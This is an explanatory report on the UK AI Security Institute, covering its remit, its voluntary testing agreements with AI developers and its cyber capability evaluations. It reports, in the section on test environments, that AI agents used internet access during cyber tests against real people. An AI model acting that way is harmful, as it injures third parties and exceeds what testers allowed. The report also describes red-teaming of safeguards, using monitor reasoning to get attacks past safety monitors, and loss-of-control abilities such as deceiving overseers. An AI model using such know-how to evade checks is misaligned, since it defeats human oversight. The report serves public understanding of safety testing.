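# The UK AI Security Institute: voluntary testing of frontier AI and the limits of government certification

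## What the AI Security Institute is and what it is not

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models for risks to national security and public safety. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it in February 2025. AISI often tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. No statute lets it demand access to a model, and it does not decide whether a company may release one.

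An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose: the same model can draft a letter, explain a chemistry paper or write software. A model connected to tools such as a web browser can also work through long tasks with little supervision, and is then called an agent. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the boundary moves as new models are released. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that set out the plan for AISI, acknowledges that people disagree about the term. It also includes in AISI's scope some narrow systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm is high.

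A general-purpose model picks up its abilities in training, so even its developer cannot learn them from a specification. Someone has to test the model to find out what it can do.

### From taskforce to institute

Sunak launched AISI on 2 November 2023, at the close of the first AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it was to test frontier models before and after release. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that April, and kept its research team and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's AI industry, stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which left AISI with the research and the testing.

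There were three reasons for a government to do this work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In 2023, the companies that built advanced models ran most evaluations of them internally, and outsiders could not verify the results. Developers also had no common standard for their safety research. Finally, some of the most important tests, such as those on weapons, require secret knowledge that the UK government argued only states hold. The government gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

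The government gave AISI three functions: evaluating models, researching how to make AI safer, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It included research partly because ministers doubted that evaluations alone could establish how risky a system is. Competition law and commercial secrecy limit what AI firms can tell one another, and ministers thought a trusted intermediary could pass on some of that information. AISI also became the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

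AISI has since begun to fund outside research as well. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the backers. AISI therefore leads a research programme supported by a company whose models it tests, which is ordinary for a research partner but would look odd for an inspector.

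### The change of name

AISI began with a wide remit. The 2023 paper set four priorities for its early evaluations: capabilities that could help someone do deliberate harm; effects on society, such as biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy; the strength of a model's protections; and loss of human control.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. "Security", he wrote, better described an institute concerned with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling through other programmes. Under its new duties, a criminal misuse team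 would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and AISI would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether "open or closed". An open (more precisely, open-weight) model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall it.

How much changed is disputed. In the announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quotes Hogarth, still the chair, as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. The 2023 paper supports them on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not on bias, which was one of the original priorities and which Kyle removed. AISI still worked on some social questions, and later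 published a large study in *Science* of how well chatbots persuade people.

Kyle closed his letter by arguing that the government must consider risks from "the models themselves", acting without human direction. This counts against reading the new name as a shift in focus from AI models to malicious people.

### The risks that AISI studies

Four dangers recur throughout AISI's work. In a cyber attack, a model might find a flaw in somebody's software and use it to break in, or coach a person through doing so. With chemical and biological weapons, the worry is mainly about know-how. A model that patiently explains a procedure and corrects mistakes could bring a weapon within reach of people who lack the training to make one. Officials call capabilities like these dual-use, because the skill that finds a flaw for a burglar also finds it for the owner who wants to repair it. A high score on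 such a test therefore shows what a model could contribute to an attack. It does not show that an attack will happen, which depends on who has the model, what they want and which safeguards stand in their way. (Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks.)

Criminal misuse covers more familiar offences that AI makes cheaper or easier. The government's examples in 2025 were fraud and creating child sexual abuse images.

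Loss of control is the possibility that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does, even if nobody is misusing it. Nobody can test for that directly in advance, so AISI was to look for abilities that would make it possible: deceiving the people in charge, copying itself to other computers, and adapting when someone tries to intervene. The 2023 paper also tentatively raised the use of AI to build more powerful AI, which has since become a leading concern. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, AISI's directors wrote that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

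### Its place in government, its people and its money

AISI spent its first years inside DSIT. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up that department within weeks and spread its functions across Whitehall. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, lists the transfer of responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office under the heading of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This office brings together 10 Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and the cabinet. A page on AISI's website dated 30 November still placed the institute in DSIT.

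The move put AISI much nearer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers. It is still awkward that the same part of government houses the testers and is responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI. The new Office also contains an AI Taskforce, which runs overall AI strategy and is a different body from the 2023 taskforce.

AISI's leadership changed over the same summer. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had already handed over to an interim director, Adam Beaumont, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Henry de Zoete took over. De Zoete, a technology founder and former government adviser, had helped to set up AISI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, who had been head of safety in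 the taskforce that became AISI and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, became chief strategy officer. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI is small for the attention it gets. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, put the staff at roughly 100, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI claims on its website to have over 100 technical staff alone, so the total is probably somewhat higher.

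AISI's funding is hard to establish because the published figures cover different things. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, gave an annual budget of about £66 million, and £240 million from the government in 2025. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without giving a period. These sums may well overlap, so they should not be added together. The annual figure is the most useful, and a second source roughly supports it. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026) put the funding of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, or £60 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used.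 The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI); as recently as May it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Measuring, advising, compelling and vouching

AISI cannot enter a company uninvited or order it to stop its work, though press descriptions can suggest otherwise. Mint called it a "watchdog" in a headline, and the New York Times likened some of its staff to weapons inspectors. Much confusion about what AISI's tests achieve comes from treating four separate jobs as one.

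An engineer who measures how much carbon monoxide a gas boiler in a rented flat gives out is acting as an evaluator, and her measurement covers one boiler on one day. If she then advises the landlord to replace the burner before winter, she is acting as an adviser, and he can ignore the advice. A regulator has the legal power to order him to shut the boiler down and to fine him if he refuses. A certifier signs a document stating that the boiler meets a published standard, and tenants who have never met the engineer rely on that document.

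One person may do more than one of these jobs, and all of them may start from the same carbon monoxide reading. But the regulator needs a statute, and the certifier needs a standard and enough confidence in the measurement to answer for it if a tenant falls ill. The evaluator can work without a statute or a standard, as long as somebody lets her into the flat.

AISI is an evaluator. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, and in December 2025 it published two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report kept to measurement, and DIGIT noted that it was "not intended to make policy recommendations".

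Elsewhere AISI does advise, though less formally. Until September 2026 Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 30 November Burnham based much of his evidence to a committee of MPs on the directors' letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and had the letter published that afternoon. Ministers and companies can disregard such advice. When the UK government founded AISI, it said that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine regulation.

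AISI still has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in November in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Burnham's wording fits their description. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's release on his evidence to MPs, he "asked" AI companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation. AISI is also not responsible for investigating accidents. The 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to look into incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

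AISI deliberately does not vouch for models. The founding paper ruled out designating any system "safe", left every release decision to others, and said that evaluations are not pass/fail tests. Ministers justified this caution on technical grounds, saying that an evaluation may miss the limits of what a model can do and may fail to establish that its safeguards work. AISI issues no certificates, so a developer that mentions its testing when launching a model is reporting only that the testing took place.

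The work on standards is the part of this most likely to change. The Treasury's new money is partly for developing them, and Downing Street has promised that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A published standard would provide one thing that certifiers need and AI has so far lacked. Someone would still have to assess a particular model against it and certify the result, and the government has not given AISI that job.

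## How the institute gets to test unreleased models

An unreleased model runs on its developer's computers, so AISI can test it only if the developer gives it an account, shares documents or builds a special version for testing. At two international summits, developers agreed in joint statements to cooperate on testing, and several then made separate agreements with the British government. AISI and the companies have published a good deal about what AISI receives, but very little about the terms.

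### The commitments at Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records what was agreed at the Bletchley summit, does not commit any company to giving AISI access to a model, although people often trace the institute's access to a promise that companies made there. On 2 November 2023, ten companies, ten countries and the European Union recognised the importance of working with governments to test the next generation of models, and agreed that tests for harmful capabilities should take place both before and after release. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

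According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico found in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. If the four did make that promise, it is not in the published statement.

The statement also gave Britain a weak claim to test most of these models. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. Most of the ten companies are American and Mistral is French. On a literal reading, this left Britain with little besides Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed on their territory, and they planned to share results with countries where a model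 would be used. The UK government's press release presented the agreement as a move away from companies having sole responsibility for determining whether their models are safe, though the companies still decided whether to release them.

Sixteen companies made a broader set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks and to assess their models before deployment. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they should also consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and by "their home governments". An American company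 could therefore meet this commitment without dealing with AISI.

Neither set of commitments is legally binding. Computer Weekly asked DSIT when it would push for mandatory ones, and DSIT replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Agreements with four developers

To test a particular model, AISI has to arrange access with its developer. It has agreed a memorandum of understanding with some developers, a document that records what both parties intend to do, usually without creating legal duties.

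Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025, the day before Kyle renamed the institute. The published text describes a "shared intention" to work together on the opportunities of advanced AI, which is the language of a political understanding rather than a contract. Anthropic also has an agreement with AISI itself. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions that agreement and describes the work as voluntary, but does not give the agreement's terms.

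OpenAI's memorandum followed on 21 July 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) also records a "shared intent", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment* describes it as voluntary and not legally binding. For AISI, the memorandum added a programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI was already giving AISI its frontier models to evaluate, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*, so the memorandum cannot have been the source of that access.

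The clearest terms are in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025). Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", along with information about AI capabilities, signs of accelerating progress and emerging security risks. The memorandum lasts for 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding, and creates no financial commitments. It doesn't define "priority" or require access before release.

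The memorandum also allows for "existing or future binding agreements", so a confidentiality contract could exist alongside it, although the memorandum does not mention one. On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on joint research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* described this as building on two years of collaboration that already included model testing. In the company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) presented the research as part of its wider work with the British government.

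In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both AISI and its American counterpart, including joint work to test Microsoft's frontier models and assess their safeguards. The British agreement also covers research into how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. AISI's shorter announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, covers the same subjects. Neither mentions access before release, how long the agreement lasts or whether it binds either party.

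### A collaboration from start to finish

The public record does not show whether AISI or the developer usually makes the first approach. Anthropic says its relationship with AISI began with consultations and grew to include access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of development. With such a relationship in place, AISI may not need to negotiate access from scratch for each new model.

OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025 is the best-documented example of what happens next. In May, AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which means attacking them deliberately to find their weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

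- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with some of the protections removed
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content
- the option of having particular protections switched off during a test

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour. Otherwise it might have locked the testers out for doing their job.

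The two teams met about once a week, through the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. OpenAI also built custom configurations for later tests based on AISI's findings. OpenAI describes this as continuing work not tied to any one launch. Anthropic and its government testers communicated daily at critical times.

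OpenAI saw the results long before the public did, which makes sense for security flaws. It worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI and made repairs during the collaboration. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American testers. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that AISI had received non-public tools and details of safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' websites for more. The fullest public descriptions of AISI's access in these two cases come from the companies being tested.

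Several terms remain unknown. The Google DeepMind memorandum requires both sides to follow data protection law but has no clause on commercial secrets. It sets no minimum time for testing a model before release and does not mention who may read AISI's findings before publication. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover these points either. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a developer has a contractual right to comment on a draft, remove details from it or prevent AISI from publishing it.

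### What each level of access reveals and risks

Letting a tester see more of a model helps the tester find out more, but it also increases the damage a leak could do. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map that trade-off in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. They drew on three workshops and contributions from 39 experts.

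Google, which has an interest in how much access testers get, supported the project. The report covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators. AISI is neither a private evaluator nor a regulator, so the findings apply to it only by analogy. Most of the risks, though, depend more on what a tester holds than on who employs them.

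Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access, taken from work by Jacob Charnock and others. With black-box access, a tester sends queries, reads the answers and gets basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may include permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

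**Ordinary queries** show what a model will do and what it refuses to do, but they are a poor guide to why. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, their choice of prompts can bias the results, and they may misjudge what caused an answer if they don't know how the model is designed. Even this access carries some risk, because a rival can collect answers in bulk and use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. OpenAI alleged in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models.

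**A version with the safeguards off** lets a tester measure what a model can do separately from what it refuses to do. When a protected model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could give a correct answer. Anthropic gave its government testers models at every stage from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on a weak version and then refine it against stronger ones. The RUSI matrix has no separate row for unprotected versions. Someone testing one may only be sending queries, which the matrix ranks among the least risky types of access overall. That rating probably understates the danger here, because a thief with the tester's password would get a model that refuses very little.

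**The model's reasoning**, or chain of thought, is the working a model writes out before it answers. Hurel and colleagues place the raw version at the grey-box level. OpenAI gave AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors, so a tester could see why a monitor had let an attack through and adjust the next attempt. The same text would help an attacker get past the monitor or copy how it works.

**Internal documents** save testers from having to search blindly. Anthropic supplied details of how its safeguards fit together, lists of known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. The same files would help an attacker get around the safeguards.

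**The weights** allow the deepest inspection. A tester who has them can study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer and, if allowed to change them, can alter the model's behaviour directly. Hurel and colleagues think white-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of risk. A leak of the weights is also the hardest to undo. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists weights among what it gave AISI. By their accounts, AISI had something close to grey-box access to the models and unusually detailed information about the safeguards.

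The RUSI matrix rates how much different types of access contribute to different types of harm. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is limited or indirect. The table shows some of the ratings, and a dash means there is no rating.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
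|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals, including weights | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The paper describes permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall. The high rating for queries under "Getting past safeguards" makes sense even though finding ways past the safeguards is often the purpose of the test, because a tester who finds a reliable method then has to keep it secret. AISI has collected several such methods. The paper calls the ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, so the matrix is better for choosing precautions than for estimating how likely a leak is.

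Some of those precautions belong in a contract. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that protect intellectual property, require testers to destroy data, forbid them from logging the model's answers to train a copy of it, and end access on a fixed date. Testers would also have to report breaches, and to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours. AISI's unpublished agreements probably contain terms like these, but no public evidence shows which ones.

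### Why the arrangements are voluntary

In 2023 there were practical reasons to set AISI up without statutory powers. Sunak's government made clear in its Bletchley statement that it wanted AISI ready to test models due for release the following year. Parliament was unlikely to settle in time which models a law would cover, what developers would have to hand over and what would happen if they refused.

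Most of the developers are also abroad. Even for Google DeepMind, the party to the memorandum with the UK government is Google LLC, at an address in Mountain View, California. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it would find it much harder to enforce a demand for an unreleased model held on American servers.

Trust is another reason. OpenAI's engineers built special configurations for AISI and met its testers weekly. A legal order can force a developer to provide a login and documents, but it is less likely to get an engineer to volunteer where the weak points are. This argument has limits, since banks talk regularly with regulators that have strong legal powers, which shows that such powers can exist alongside willing cooperation. Under the present arrangements, though, a developer can reduce AISI's access without breaking any law.

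### Why developers take part

Developers get skilled security testing, apparently without paying for it. The Google DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a fee. OpenAI used AISI's reports to fix its products, retrain some of its filters and correct faults in how it enforced its rules. AISI was one of several testers, and OpenAI says its wider testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

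Governments also know things about threats that companies cannot easily learn elsewhere. Anthropic points to their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker might operate. Microsoft describes the expertise needed to test for national security risks as "uniquely held" by AISI, its American counterpart and the agencies they work with. This may help explain why AISI gets information that other testers do not. Hurel and colleagues cite a British government paper from September 2025 which found that evaluators in the private assurance market "struggle to access the information they need". In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic described how much they had given AISI.

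The companies also openly acknowledge that testing helps their reputation. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis builds trust in its systems and that such work increases the adoption of AI, while Microsoft hoped for "public trust and confidence". Government testing may reassure customers deciding whether to rely on a model, even though AISI doesn't vouch for the result.

It is harder to show that companies cooperate to avoid regulation. None of the four gives this motive in its public account, and a company that had it would have little reason to say so. OpenAI comes closest when it writes that working together helps governments develop "technically-grounded best practices" that speed up innovation. That suggests an interest in influencing future rules, which is different from wanting no rules.

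Commercial interests are easier to see. Although the Google DeepMind memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for public contracts, the company uses the same document to offer AISI access to its models and to discuss supplying AI to the British state. The section on AI security follows plans to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and to develop another based on England's national curriculum.

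## How it measures dangerous capabilities

Once AISI has access to a model, it has to turn a general worry into something it can count. One such worry is that the model could help someone break into a company's computers. AISI's cyber tests are the best documented and show most clearly how it does this.

### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might do what harm and how. For example, a criminal might use a model to break into a company's network without human guidance. The model would need several separate skills, which might include finding flaws in programs, working out how software functions without seeing its source code (reverse engineering), attacking websites and breaking weak encryption.

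AISI tests each skill with its own tasks, usually capture-the-flag challenges, a format taken from hacking competitions. The testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. By July 2026 AISI had 96 of these narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

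A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the testers use a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results so the model can continue. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. AISI also gave some agents internet access during cyber tests, because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had used this access against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and was ready to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

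The next step is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A model may get a low score because it is weak or because the testers set it up badly. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of the scaffold around one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers measure how much work a model does in tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes. With the best scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. AISI does not make this effort for every model, and developers often do not let it train a model further, so its scores may well understate what a determined user could get from a model.

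A model can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next, so AISI repeats each task. It gave models ten attempts per task for most results in the Trends Report and five for many later cyber tests. A cyber task is simple to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. A model that finds it in three of ten attempts scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across all the tasks. Each task counts equally, so the overall score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model.

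The difficulty levels allow models to be compared with people. In late 2023, the best models completed apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later, they completed them about half the time. No model completed an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI allowed it up to 50 million tokens per attempt. "Expert" describes the experience a person would need for the task, but a model that passes may still lack much of what an experienced professional knows.

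### What Inspect does

AISI tests models with Inspect, software it made open source in April 2024. Inspect gives a model a task, runs the commands it generates, returns the results and marks the final answer. Doing this by hand would be impractical with hundreds of tasks and ten attempts at each. AISI said at the time that Inspect had components for writing the model's instructions, connecting it to tools, continuing a conversation over many turns and having another model grade the answers. An evaluator can swap one model for another without changing the rest of the test, which makes the scores easier to compare.

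AISI has since built more tools around it. Inspect Evals contains dozens of ready-made tests, Inspect Cyber is a framework for creating cyber tasks, and the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps evaluators contain the agents they test. Inspect Scout helps them analyse transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a run. In 2026, AISI released Transect, which helps people follow a long run and check their interpretation against the transcript, and optstop, which determines when to stop repeating a test so that evaluators can use their computing power where the results are still uncertain.

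Other researchers can inspect and reuse many of AISI's testing tools, but they cannot rerun its most sensitive tests because AISI withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

### Time horizons

A success rate becomes less useful as models approach 100%, so AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, using a method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

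AISI first works out how long each narrow cyber task takes a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. This is the time an expert would need, and the model may have taken more or less.

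The Trends Report used a threshold of 50% rather than 80%, and by that easier standard the best models' time horizons had passed an hour by mid-2025. Horizons at the two thresholds are not comparable, although their growth rates may be.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both thresholds. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first estimate implies that the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the second by a factor of about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

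Some of the fall from 8 months to 4.7 may come from the choice of starting date. The eight-month trend in the Trends Report starts in early 2023, well before reasoning models. Working with ten security professionals, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months when measured from 2019 but 5.7 months when measured from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's results on software tasks. The recent estimates are fairly close to one another, but they all rely on METR's method and would share any flaw in it.

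AISI's 4.7-month estimate depends little on any one model, since leaving one out only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, so AISI can tell that both models were above the trend but not by how much.

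AISI limits such models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the cap they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap also makes models from different years easier to compare, but it understates what the newer ones can do. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so a doubling time depends partly on the limit testers choose.

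### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Short tasks do not test whether a model can combine many skills and keep going when something fails, as an attacker has to. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The best known is "The Last Ones", an imitation corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model begins with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

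Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven it did not finish. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the industrial equipment.

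AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. In May it reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as reliable, but it completed a range that the earlier one had not. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify which version AISI tested.

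Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI planted a route to the target. AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

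AISI built a harder test, Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no planted route. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. The work took five months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

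On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure used in headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because both models succeeded in every run they completed, their results on this range now differ only in time and cost.

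The models also formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, a better scaffold or a human helper could improve them. But a configuration mistake in the range gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of the network's standard protections. Automated security software was running, but nobody was there to respond to an intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

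Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The result also doesn't show that a model could get past a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range had no defenders, but that is little reassurance to a company with old systems and nobody monitoring them.

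### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so AISI estimates how long defenders have before these models catch up with closed ones, whose weights stay private. It matches an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had similar results, then counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

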